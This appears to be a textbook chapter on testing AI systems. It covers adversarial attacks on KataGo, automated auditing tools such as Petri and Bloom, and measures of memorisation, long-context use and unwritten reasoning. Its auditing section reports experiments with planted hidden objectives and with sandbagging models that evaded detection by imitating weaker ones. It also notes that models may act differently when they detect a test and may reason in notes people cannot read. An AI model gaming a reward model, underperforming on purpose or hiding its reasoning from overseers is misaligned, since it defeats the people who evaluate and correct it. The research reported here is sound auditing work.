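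Ribeiro and colleagues gave CheckList to a team responsible for a commercial program that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The team had already tested the program extensively but still found new bugs. In a separate study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people who did not. Somebody still has to think of each ability to test, so later researchers have looked for ways to generate the list of abilities automatically.

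### Using features inside the model

Bohacek and colleagues take their list from the model itself, which makes their method a white-box test. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal numbers at each token as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Another language model labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it. One label is "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

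The method, Competency Gaps, takes a set of benchmarks, the model's score on every question and the strength of every feature on every question. If mᵢ is the model's score on question i, and sᵢ the feature's average strength over that question's tokens, then the score for the feature is

Σ mᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

A feature's score is the model's average accuracy, with each question weighted by how strongly it activates the feature. If a feature has strengths of 4, 1 and 0 on three questions, and the model gets only the first one wrong, the feature scores 1/5, or 20%, although the model's plain average is 67%. Adding up the strengths alone shows how thoroughly a benchmark covers each feature, which can reveal gaps in the test.

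On ten benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B did well on features related to programming and to promising help. It did badly on features related to politely refusing inappropriate requests and on some related to dates and palindromes. The benchmarks never activated 314 of the features, including one for explaining why the assistant needs more information. In a separate analysis, Bohacek and colleagues found that SWE-bench barely covers compilers or computer security.

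The feature labels can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B handles only text, yet one of its lowest-scoring features had a label about adjusting the contrast of images. When Bohacek and colleagues looked at the underlying examples, they found tutorials and scripts for image editing. They also acknowledge that a low score may mean only that a feature is active on hard questions. "Mathematical addition operator" was among the lowest-scoring features, but a model that adds well would still score badly on it if plus signs appeared mostly in difficult algebra. The features' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014 when Bohacek and colleagues dropped a random fifth of the questions 100 times, but this stability does not rule out confounding. The method also cannot reveal that a model lacks an internal feature for something.

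All three methods identify places where a repair might be worthwhile, but they don't search for the worst thing the system can be made to do, which is what an adversary wants to know.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Researchers have studied adversarial search particularly closely in Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program can improve on the network's first guess by searching through possible continuations. The amount of search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with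 4,096 visits is much stronger than any human.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new network, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its likely move in any position but had no access to the weights. Because the adversary began by playing random moves, the researchers matched it first with early, weak versions of KataGo, then with later ones, and finally with versions that used more search.

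The first adversary they produced won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

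They repeated the attack against the patched program and found a far more serious weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or so before the capture. Against the unpatched KataGo, this adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search and 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. When KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72%. That last figure comes from only 50 games, so the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 83%.

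The adversary is a terrible Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it easily, as the game records in *Human games* show. Yet the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Someone who ranked the novice, the adversary and KataGo by their results against ordinary opponents would not have guessed that the adversary was a threat to KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally decide the game. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* reports a series in which he won 14 games out of 15. He is an unusually strong player, though, at about sixth dan as an amateur according to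 *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which warns readers that they probably could not do the same.

Pelrine's version of the attack also worked better than the adversary's against other programs. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both strong Go programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other people used the same idea against several more programs. The adversary had learned moves that suited KataGo, whereas a person who studied the adversary's games could understand the general plan and adapt it.

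### What three defences achieved

The flaw looked easy to repair because a beginner can learn to defend against the attack, but KataGo's developers only partly fixed it. In December 2022, they began running a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was already under way. The existing adversary soon stopped working, and won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different form of the same attack.

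In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others that were more ambitious. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suspected that the convolutional network's local view caused the weakness.

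| Version of KataGo | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original, 2022 | Ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
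| Nine rounds of training | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and so did more search. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adversary won only 27% of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits. But every defended version remained vulnerable to some adversary, and finding one usually took a small fraction of the computation used to train the defended program. The "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings and induces KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, took 6%. The adversary that beat the nine-round version 81% of the time took less than 5%.

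The transformer's defeat ruled out the convolutional network as the cause of the flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training a program only against itself. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, gives a plausible reason. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, and they come in an enormous number of varieties, differing in size, contents and the number of free points each group has. Self-play therefore gives KataGo too few examples to learn the general rule, though a few thousand examples of one variety are enough to teach it that variety.

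In August 2026, the KataGo project added its first transformer networks to its public training run. It describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The Go results give some reason to expect that adversaries can beat these networks too, but attacks often fail to carry over from one defended system to another. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), researchers trained six defended agents and ran 432 versions of an attack against them, each version with different training settings. The most damaging 5% of versions overlapped little from one agent to the next. Measuring how robust the new KataGo networks are will therefore require training an adversary against them.

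### Automated agents that probe for unwanted behaviour

An adversary in Go can learn from who wins each game, but a conversation has no winner, so someone has to decide whether the model did anything wrong. Developers increasingly use language models both to probe for weaknesses and to judge the responses.

Anthropic released Petri, a widely used tool for finding weaknesses in models, in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Petri*, a researcher supplies an idea to test, and an automated agent turns it into conversations with the model, playing the user and simulating any tools the model tries to use. The software then scores and summarises what the model did. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* describes the first trials, which covered 14 leading models and found both deception and whistleblowing, where a model reports apparent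 wrongdoing on its own initiative.

Later versions of Petri mostly try to make the tests harder to recognise, since a model may behave differently if it detects one. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against detection, along with 70 new scenarios. Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, lets researchers adjust the probing agent and the tested model separately. An add-on called Dish runs the tests inside the harness the model would have in real use, with its real standing instructions. Anthropic also connected Petri, which looks broadly for anything worrying, to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth.

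Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so for a time the same company built the models, the test and the judge. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, in May 2026.

An automated judge can miss bad behaviour or raise a false alarm, and when bad behaviour is rare, most of its reports are false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 conversations contain deception, a judge that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce 1,094 reports, of which under 9% are correct. A designer may accept this, because they can read the flagged conversations. But the reports would be a bad basis for comparing two models, because most of the difference between the models' scores could come from the judge's errors.

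Misses are harder to measure, because nobody knows how many weaknesses there were to find. One solution is to put some there.

### Planting a flaw to test the testers

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could discover a language model's hidden aim. Developers often post-train with a reward model, a program that scores outputs as a stand-in for people's preferences. Marks and colleagues taught a language model about systematic errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had apparently acquired a general aim of scoring well with the reward model. Four teams who knew none of this then investigated it. Three discovered the aim by examining the training data, studying the model's internal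 features and provoking it in conversation. The fourth had only black-box access and failed.

Anthropic later had an automated investigator examine the same model. A single investigation identified the hidden aim about 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. When Anthropic introduced Petri, it said its earlier auditing agents could reliably flag misaligned behaviour. Both can be true because noticing odd behaviour is easier than working out its cause, but a designer who wants to repair the model needs to know the cause.

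Bloom did better at a narrower task. Anthropic gave it ten models with planted quirks, and in nine cases its scores distinguished the altered model from an ordinary one. With only ten trials, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 60% to 98%. Bloom also had the advantage of being given the behaviour to look for.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team altered some of five models to hide their ability by deliberately doing badly on certain tests. Another team tried to work out which models had been altered, but could not do so reliably. The black-box methods failed when the altered models imitated a weaker model.

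Testers can learn from such experiments how often they miss flaws like the planted ones. A natural flaw may be harder to find, because nobody designed it to fit a one-sentence description, or easier, because nobody tried to hide it. If the Go researchers had planted a weakness in KataGo to test their methods, they probably wouldn't have thought of one involving rings.

### What an empty search shows

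How much an unsuccessful search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the system has a flaw of a certain kind, and s the chance that the search finds such a flaw if it exists. If the search finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the probability that the flaw exists falls to

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If p is 50%, a search that finds nothing lowers it only to about 47% when the method succeeds 13% of the time, as the single automated investigation did. With a success rate of 42%, p falls to 37%. If the method finds nine flaws in ten, a search that finds nothing would lower p to 9%, provided the method was equally good at finding this flaw.

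The trial-count formula from the previous section cannot give a value for s. By that formula, KataGo's 50 games without a loss in 2023 rule out a loss rate above about 6%, but only against that adversary, which had stopped learning. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won almost half its games. Years of ordinary use cannot give a value for s either. People had played and studied KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before them.

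Even an extensive search for flaws can stop too early. When Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the nine-round version, it did well when KataGo searched little but stalled at a 4% win rate against 4,096 visits, after 1,401 days of computation on a single graphics processor. That result alone could have suggested that the defence works once KataGo searches enough, but the adversary from the ninth round won 42% of its games against the same version at 65,536 visits. During the nine rounds, several adversaries also did poorly against the version they were training to beat, and those versions looked robust until the last adversary defeated all of them. According to KataGo's developer, a typical adversary finds one or two flaws, somewhat arbitrarily, and then nothing drives it to find others. So even a successful search doesn't show how many flaws remain.

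A search that finds no flaw therefore shows only that people with a certain amount of access, time and computation, using certain methods, did not find one. This can still be very useful. If a competent team with full access has searched for three months without success, the registrar can reasonably stop worrying about the litigant, who has a weekend and can reach the court's system only through its public website, but she still has reason to worry about a state or a rival developer. The result also becomes less reassuring over time, as methods improve and computation gets cheaper, even if the system stays the same.

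### Whether to publish a weakness

Somebody who finds a weakness has to decide whom to tell. Wang and colleagues published their code and games, gave records of the games to KataGo's main developer, and let the public play against the adversary for a month. KataGo's developers changed its training about a month after the first version of the paper appeared. Other people confirmed the flaw independently, and Tseng and colleagues could show that the repair was inadequate, which would have been difficult if the attack had been secret. Disclosure also helps users. For example, a registrar who knows that her system mistranslates a certain phrase can have a lawyer check every document that contains it.

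The case against publishing a weakness is that it also helps adversaries, who may exploit the weakness before the designer can repair it. Nobody seems to have used the ring attack before the paper appeared, and afterwards people used it to beat several of the best Go programs. By May 2024, more than a year of repairs had not removed the flaw. Wang and colleagues also warn that an attacker could develop an attack on a freely available system and then use it on a closed one, as happened with the Go programs. Repairs are also slow to reach open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

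The harm done by publishing a weakness depends on what the system is for. When a Go program loses, its users lose only a game, and the knowledge gained was probably far more valuable. For a system whose failure could injure people, the usual compromise in computer security seems sensible. The finder tells the developer privately, allows a fixed period for repairs and then publishes. The finder can also announce that a weakness exists, and how often it causes failures, without publishing the method, but outsiders then have to trust the finder unless an independent tester sees the details. The fixed period matters because a developer who can postpone publication until the repair is finished has little reason to hurry, and KataGo's history suggests that some repairs may never be finished.

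Because the testing tool Petri is public, outsiders can use it to check a developer's claims about its models, but a developer can also train a model on the public scenarios. A serious audit should therefore include at least some new scenarios.

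## Testing the learner's design: memory, context and steps of computation

More training cannot fix a weakness if the learner lacks a mechanism the task needs, though designers usually try it first. Bieger and colleagues point out, for example, that it makes no sense to explain something by analogy to a learner that cannot reason by analogy.

Suppose an English judgment mentions on page 1 that the appellant is a woman, and on page 60 calls her only "the appellant". The French on page 60 should be *l'appelante*, not *l'appelant*. A system that translates one page at a time cannot see page 1 when it translates page 60, so it has to guess the gender, however much French it learns. A system that takes in the whole judgment may still get it wrong, either because it never learned the feminine form or because it makes poor use of details that far back. More training in French would fix only the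 first of these problems.

### What a tester can read off the design

Anyone who has a model's weights can count them, and can usually find the number of layers and the numerical precision in the accompanying files. For a commercial model, the documentation normally states at least the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. These figures set upper limits on what the learner can do, but a tester has to infer how close it comes to those limits from its behaviour.

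A learner that passes a test can do at least what the test requires, but a failure doesn't establish the limit of the learner's ability, because the learner may have the mechanism and not have used it.

### How much a model can store

A model that continues a sentence correctly may have memorised it or learned enough grammar to work out the ending, which makes memorisation hard to measure. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, solved this problem by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn.

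Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was a random choice from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 is 2^11, a token carries 11 bits of information and a string carries 704. A dataset of N strings therefore contains 704N bits. After training, Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits someone would still need to write down the dataset with the model's help. A token to which the model assigns probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 11 if the model is guessing and 0 if it is certain and right. The amount memorised is the difference:

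bits memorised = 704N − Σ(−log₂ p)

Researchers trained small models with GPT-2's design (GPT-2 is an early OpenAI language model) on larger and larger datasets. The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of bits memorised levelled off, and this plateau is the model's capacity. The capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights). Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

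At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters would have a capacity of 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, enough for about 5.1 million of the random strings. The parameters themselves take up two gigabytes at 16 bits each. The capacity estimate is a considerable extrapolation, because the largest model in the capacity experiment had about 20 million parameters.

The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels and a different family of small models, which stored about 0.78 bits per parameter. At that rate, a billion parameters would hold only 98 megabytes. Both figures are lower bounds, since better training might let the models store more.

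Even the lower capacity figure helps a designer work out why a model lacks some piece of knowledge. A legal dictionary with 50,000 entries of 100 bytes each takes up five megabytes. If a billion-parameter model can't translate "affidavit" into French, the term probably appeared too rarely in its training data, although the dictionary does have to share space with everything else the model has learned. Capacity doesn't convert directly into a number of facts, because a model can store the regularities in real text once and reuse them. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised details of particular passages until they reached capacity, then increasingly replaced them with general patterns.

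### How much of its input a model can use

Some developers now advertise models with context windows of a million tokens or more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this number only as a limit on input length. Finding a fact in the input and reasoning about it are separate abilities, and they can fail at different input lengths.

In the simplest test, the tester hides one sentence in a long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The tester repeats this with texts of different lengths, placing the sentence near the beginning, middle or end. For the translation system, the hidden sentence could be the one revealing that the appellant is a woman.

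A test that varies the length of the context can easily change something else by accident. To avoid this, *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) uses excerpts of between 256 and 2,048 tokens that all end at the same point in a document, and scores only predictions of the last 128 tokens. The model therefore predicts the same tokens each time, with more or less text before them. If the test scored every token, changing the length would also change which tokens were scored.

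*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) claims that competing information in a text, rather than the text's length, makes it harder for a model to retrieve a fact. If so, a court judgment with three appellants would be a much harder test than one padded with irrelevant statutes, and tests that pad the input with irrelevant text would overstate how much input a model can use.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to one million tokens and separately scored abilities such as retrieval, answering questions and understanding code. In the retrieval test, the text contains eight linked items at controlled positions, and only an exact answer counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 out of 100 on inputs up to 128,000 tokens, but 49.7 on inputs up to a million. The lower average includes the shorter inputs, so the model must have averaged only about 45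 between 128,000 tokens and a million. Yet it scored 98.3 over the full range at learning a classification task from labelled examples in the input.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern. It scored 98.0 on learning from examples over the full range, but its question-answering score fell from 74.9 to 30.5. A single "usable length" for a model is therefore misleading without a stated task and required score.

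When Huang and colleagues combined all the abilities, extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, at 8.5%, and GLM-4.7, run without written reasoning, lost 60.5%. These losses don't all have the same cause, because some models could not accept the full input and did not receive the middle of the text, which the test software cut out. The results predate the models of summer and autumn 2026, which may do better.

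### What a model can work out before it writes

A language model produces each token by passing numbers through its layers once, from first to last. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back as input. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate a ceiling for the unwritten steps from the design alone. They count the longest chain of basic operations between one readable token and the next, where each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding up eight numbers counts as three operations, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the ceiling is

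11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. This comes to 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the input adds only 20 operations, so a longer text gives the model a lot more to work on but hardly any more steps in a row. The model may use far fewer steps than the ceiling allows.

Other designs have a much higher ceiling. In a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from one token to the next, the ceiling grows in proportion to the length of the text. DiffusionGemma, which repeatedly revises a whole block of text, has a ceiling 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). But if people can understand the intermediate drafts, the ratio is only 1.1. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a version of this measure to support a proposal that AI companies disclose how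 much unwritten reasoning their designs may allow.

To find out how much of this a model uses, testers ask it questions that require combining two facts, without letting it write out the steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 sets of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models on the separate facts from all the sets, and on combined questions for 450 of them, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They then tested the models on combined questions for the other 243 sets. The models had learned the separate facts and did well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once.

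A possible explanation is that the model stored the facts in the wrong order across its layers. If an earlier layer holds Hay's birthplace and a later layer supplies "Hay", the model gets the name too late to look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues forced the facts into the right order by training different layers on different facts, but the models still failed.

The failure depended on how the models were given the facts, so it did not seem to be simply a limit of their design. Llama 3 8B could answer some of the combined questions without writing out intermediate steps if both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also succeeded about 20% of the time when one fact was invented and the other was real, as in a question about who created a fictional person's favorite programming language.

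Newer models do better with real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the number of representatives Colorado has in Congress. He chose combinations of facts that models were unlikely to have memorised.

| Model | Two facts in sequence | Three facts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
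| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts in sequence, every model scored at or near chance. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 46% and 18%. Filler tokens give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they don't carry a written result back to the first layer.

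The same trick works for mathematics. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 907 mostly easy competition problems. It got 45% right when it had to answer at once, 51% when it was also given filler or the problem repeated five times, and 90.6% when it could reason in writing first. He had rejected several better-known collections because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorised their problems. It answered 80–90% of them correctly at once, and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones.

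*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler did not help the earlier models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks, but warns against assuming the same of larger models. *Reading Between the Dots* now adds evidence from inside two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. It reports that copying the numbers they stored at the filler positions from one question to another swapped the answers.

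### Facts learned in one direction

An older finding shows how hard it can be to tell what kind of limit a test has revealed. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their experiment, in which they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given the description, the models were no more likely to produce her name than random words.

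*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, got about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama got 0%. A new training method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) got much better results on reversal tasks by also training models on reversed text, with names left intact. These results are evidence against the conclusion many people had drawn from the reversal curse, that language models could not grasp a simple logical relation.

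So the failure came at least partly from how the models learned. Predicting the next word of "A is B" gives a model practice in getting from A to B but not from B to A. A designer who trains a translation system on a glossary that always puts the English before the French should therefore also test it from French into English.

### Telling a design limit from missing knowledge

To find out why the system writes *l'appelant* instead of *l'appelante* on page 60, the designer should first test it on a short passage that identifies the appellant as a woman in one sentence and mentions "the appellant" in the next. If the system writes *l'appelante*, it can use the feminine form correctly when the two sentences are adjacent. The designer then moves the same two sentences farther and farther apart, with the same kind of text between them. If the errors begin only at a distance, teaching the system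 more vocabulary will not fix them.

For combined facts, the designer would likewise look only at questions for which the model can recall both facts separately. In the experiment with one invented and one real fact, Llama 3 8B recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it could always combine the facts it recalled, it should have answered around 64% of the combined questions correctly. It answered about 20% correctly, so missing knowledge explains only part of the failure.

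The tester can also supply the facts. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables containing every fact it might need, and repeated the problem and the tables in the prompt. Without writing out any steps, it then answered all of the two-step and three-step questions and over 75% of the four-step ones. When it had to recall the facts from its weights, it did worse than Opus 4, which managed only 31% and 7%. Opus 4.5 can therefore follow several steps without writing anything down, and it mostly has difficulty recalling one fact after another.

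The tester has to check that the model did what the test required. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports how different instructions affected a diffusion language model, which can fill in its answer in any order, on 247 school maths questions. Accuracy was 45.7% when the instructions asked for the answer alone and 73–87% when they asked for steps. It was 78–85% when the instructions specified only the format of the final answer, because the model wrote out its reasoning anyway in 96% of cases. A tester who assumed that the model had answered immediately under those instructions would have wrongly concluded that written steps hardly matter.

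A low score on long procedures can also mislead, because it combines wrong answers with missing ones. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports that lengthening written procedures from 5 steps to 95 reduced the share of responses with a readable answer by 24.63%. A tester should count wrong and missing answers separately.

Even in careful tests, repeated failures are weak evidence that a learner's design makes a task impossible. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that future language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro this question 128 times each, and both answered correctly every time.

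### What a harness can supply

A model's harness, the software around it, can often make up for a missing mechanism by keeping information outside the model and returning it as input when needed. If the translation system loses track of the appellant over 60 pages, the harness can keep a list of the parties and insert it before every page. A search tool can look up a legal term that isn't in the weights, and a notepad lets the model save an intermediate result and read it later.

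A ceiling calculated for the model alone therefore doesn't apply to the whole system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a model that can save notes people cannot read can take an unlimited number of hidden steps over time. A harness can also remove a mechanism, as when the *ATLAS* software cut the middle out of texts that were too long. Such differences are one reason the same model can score very differently under two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

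Users of a commercial model may not know what its harness is doing. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so he tried to make it answer immediately and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. He acknowledges a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning that reasoning, which would make its scores for immediate answers too high.

This hardly matters to the registrar, who is buying the whole system and can test it as she will use it. The designer should run the same judgments through the system with and without the list of parties. If *l'appelante* appears once the harness supplies the list, the model could already produce the correct French.

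## Testing what a learner knows, believes and prefers

A system may have every mechanism a task needs but still lack the necessary knowledge. Bieger and colleagues divide knowledge into beliefs (that Paris is the capital of France), skills (how to ride a bike) and priorities (that avoiding a predator matters more right now than eating). A belief here is anything the learner treats as fact, true or not.

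A tester can ask the learner, watch what it does, or read its internal activity. To find out whether the court's translation system knows what an affidavit is, for example, the designer can ask it for a definition, see how it translates documents that contain the word, or examine the numbers inside the network. Asking is easiest, but the system must be able to describe its own knowledge. Watching the system translate is closer to what the registrar cares about, though a single translation depends on many beliefs and skills at once. Reading internal activity requires access to the weights, and someone has to work out what the numbers mean.

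### Facts a model has but does not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether language models hold more facts than they express. They needed a measure of knowledge that works the same way inside and outside the model, so they defined it as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question, the measure is

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

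One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gekhman and colleagues paired each of two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. When they ranked the answers by how likely Google's Gemma 2 9B was to write each one, "BMW" came first, and the right answer ranked higher in three of the eight pairs (K = 3/8). When they showed the model each answer and ranked the answers by the probability that it would call them true, K rose to 5/8. For the internal measure, they used a probe, a small program trained to predict from the model's internal numbers whether an answer is right. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

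The full experiment covered three open-weight models and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another language model to mark them, and added the right answer if it was not among them. The probe did better than the best of three external measures for every model and question type. Its K was 40% higher on average, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, which was comparatively good at identifying right answers when given them.

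In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Under a stricter definition, which also required the model to give the right answer a very low probability, the figure was 7.2%. Luck may explain some of these cases when there are few candidates, since a random ranking would get all eight Volvo pairs right one time in 15.

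### Whether the probe finds knowledge or adds it

A probe is itself a learner, so its success might come from its own training. Gekhman and colleagues took care that the probe's training data did not reveal the tested facts, so it could not have memorised who makes the B58. The probe was also linear, so it only added up the model's internal numbers with fixed weights and could do little reasoning of its own. Because K compares answers to the same question, the probe could not score well just by detecting which questions were hard for the model.

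These precautions make it unlikely that the probe supplied the facts. It could still have learned general cues, for example that specific company names tend to be right more often than vague ones. A tester could check this by training the same kind of probe on a model that never learned the facts, since such cues would help that probe too.

The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions with marked answers and the external measures had no training. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge as hidden only if an internal measure beats every possible external one, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three external measures. A trained combination of external signals might close part of the gap.

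A model may contain information that it doesn't use. To show that it does use the information, a tester has to change the model's internal numbers and see whether the answer changes, as researchers did when they swapped stored numbers between questions in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. A successful probe alone shows only that the information can be read from those numbers. That is still useful to a designer, because a system that already contains the French for "affidavit" probably needs help producing it rather than more legal texts.

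### Grammar in use and in answers to questions

A similar mismatch affects skills. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) compared two ways to test grammar in 101 languages. Both used 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word ending, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". In the direct test, a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the other test, the model sees both sentences and picks the correct one by answering 1 or 2. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

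| Largest post-trained model in the family | Direct test | Asked which is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| TinyAya | 74.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 76.1% | 82.3% |

Judging only by its answers to direct questions, Llama 3 can barely tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, yet it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence about four times in five. Chen and Jumelet cite Hu and Levy's (2023) argument that such failures come from the extra demands of the question. The model has to understand what "grammatically correct" means, compare two sentences and reply in the right format, and it can fail at any of these even if it can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

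Gemma 4 did better when asked about grammar than on the direct test. Before post-training, it had scored about the same on both tests, 85.6% and 84.4%. Post-training lowered its direct score by nine points and the other by only two, so the reversal probably has more to do with the drop in the direct score than with any special ability to discuss grammar. A model can also define a concept correctly and then fail to use it, so testers can't assume that watching a model use a concept always reveals more than asking about it.

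In languages with little text online, the models did poorly on both tests, so there was hardly any gap between the scores. Adding a short introduction in the language being tested, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" ("This is a sentence in German"), raised direct scores mainly for these languages, so the direct test without the introduction had underestimated the models there. All of these results concern agreement between subjects and verbs or participles. Chen and Jumelet also switched off written reasoning where a model offered it, and the models might explain their grammar much better with it on.

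### Whether confidence matches accuracy

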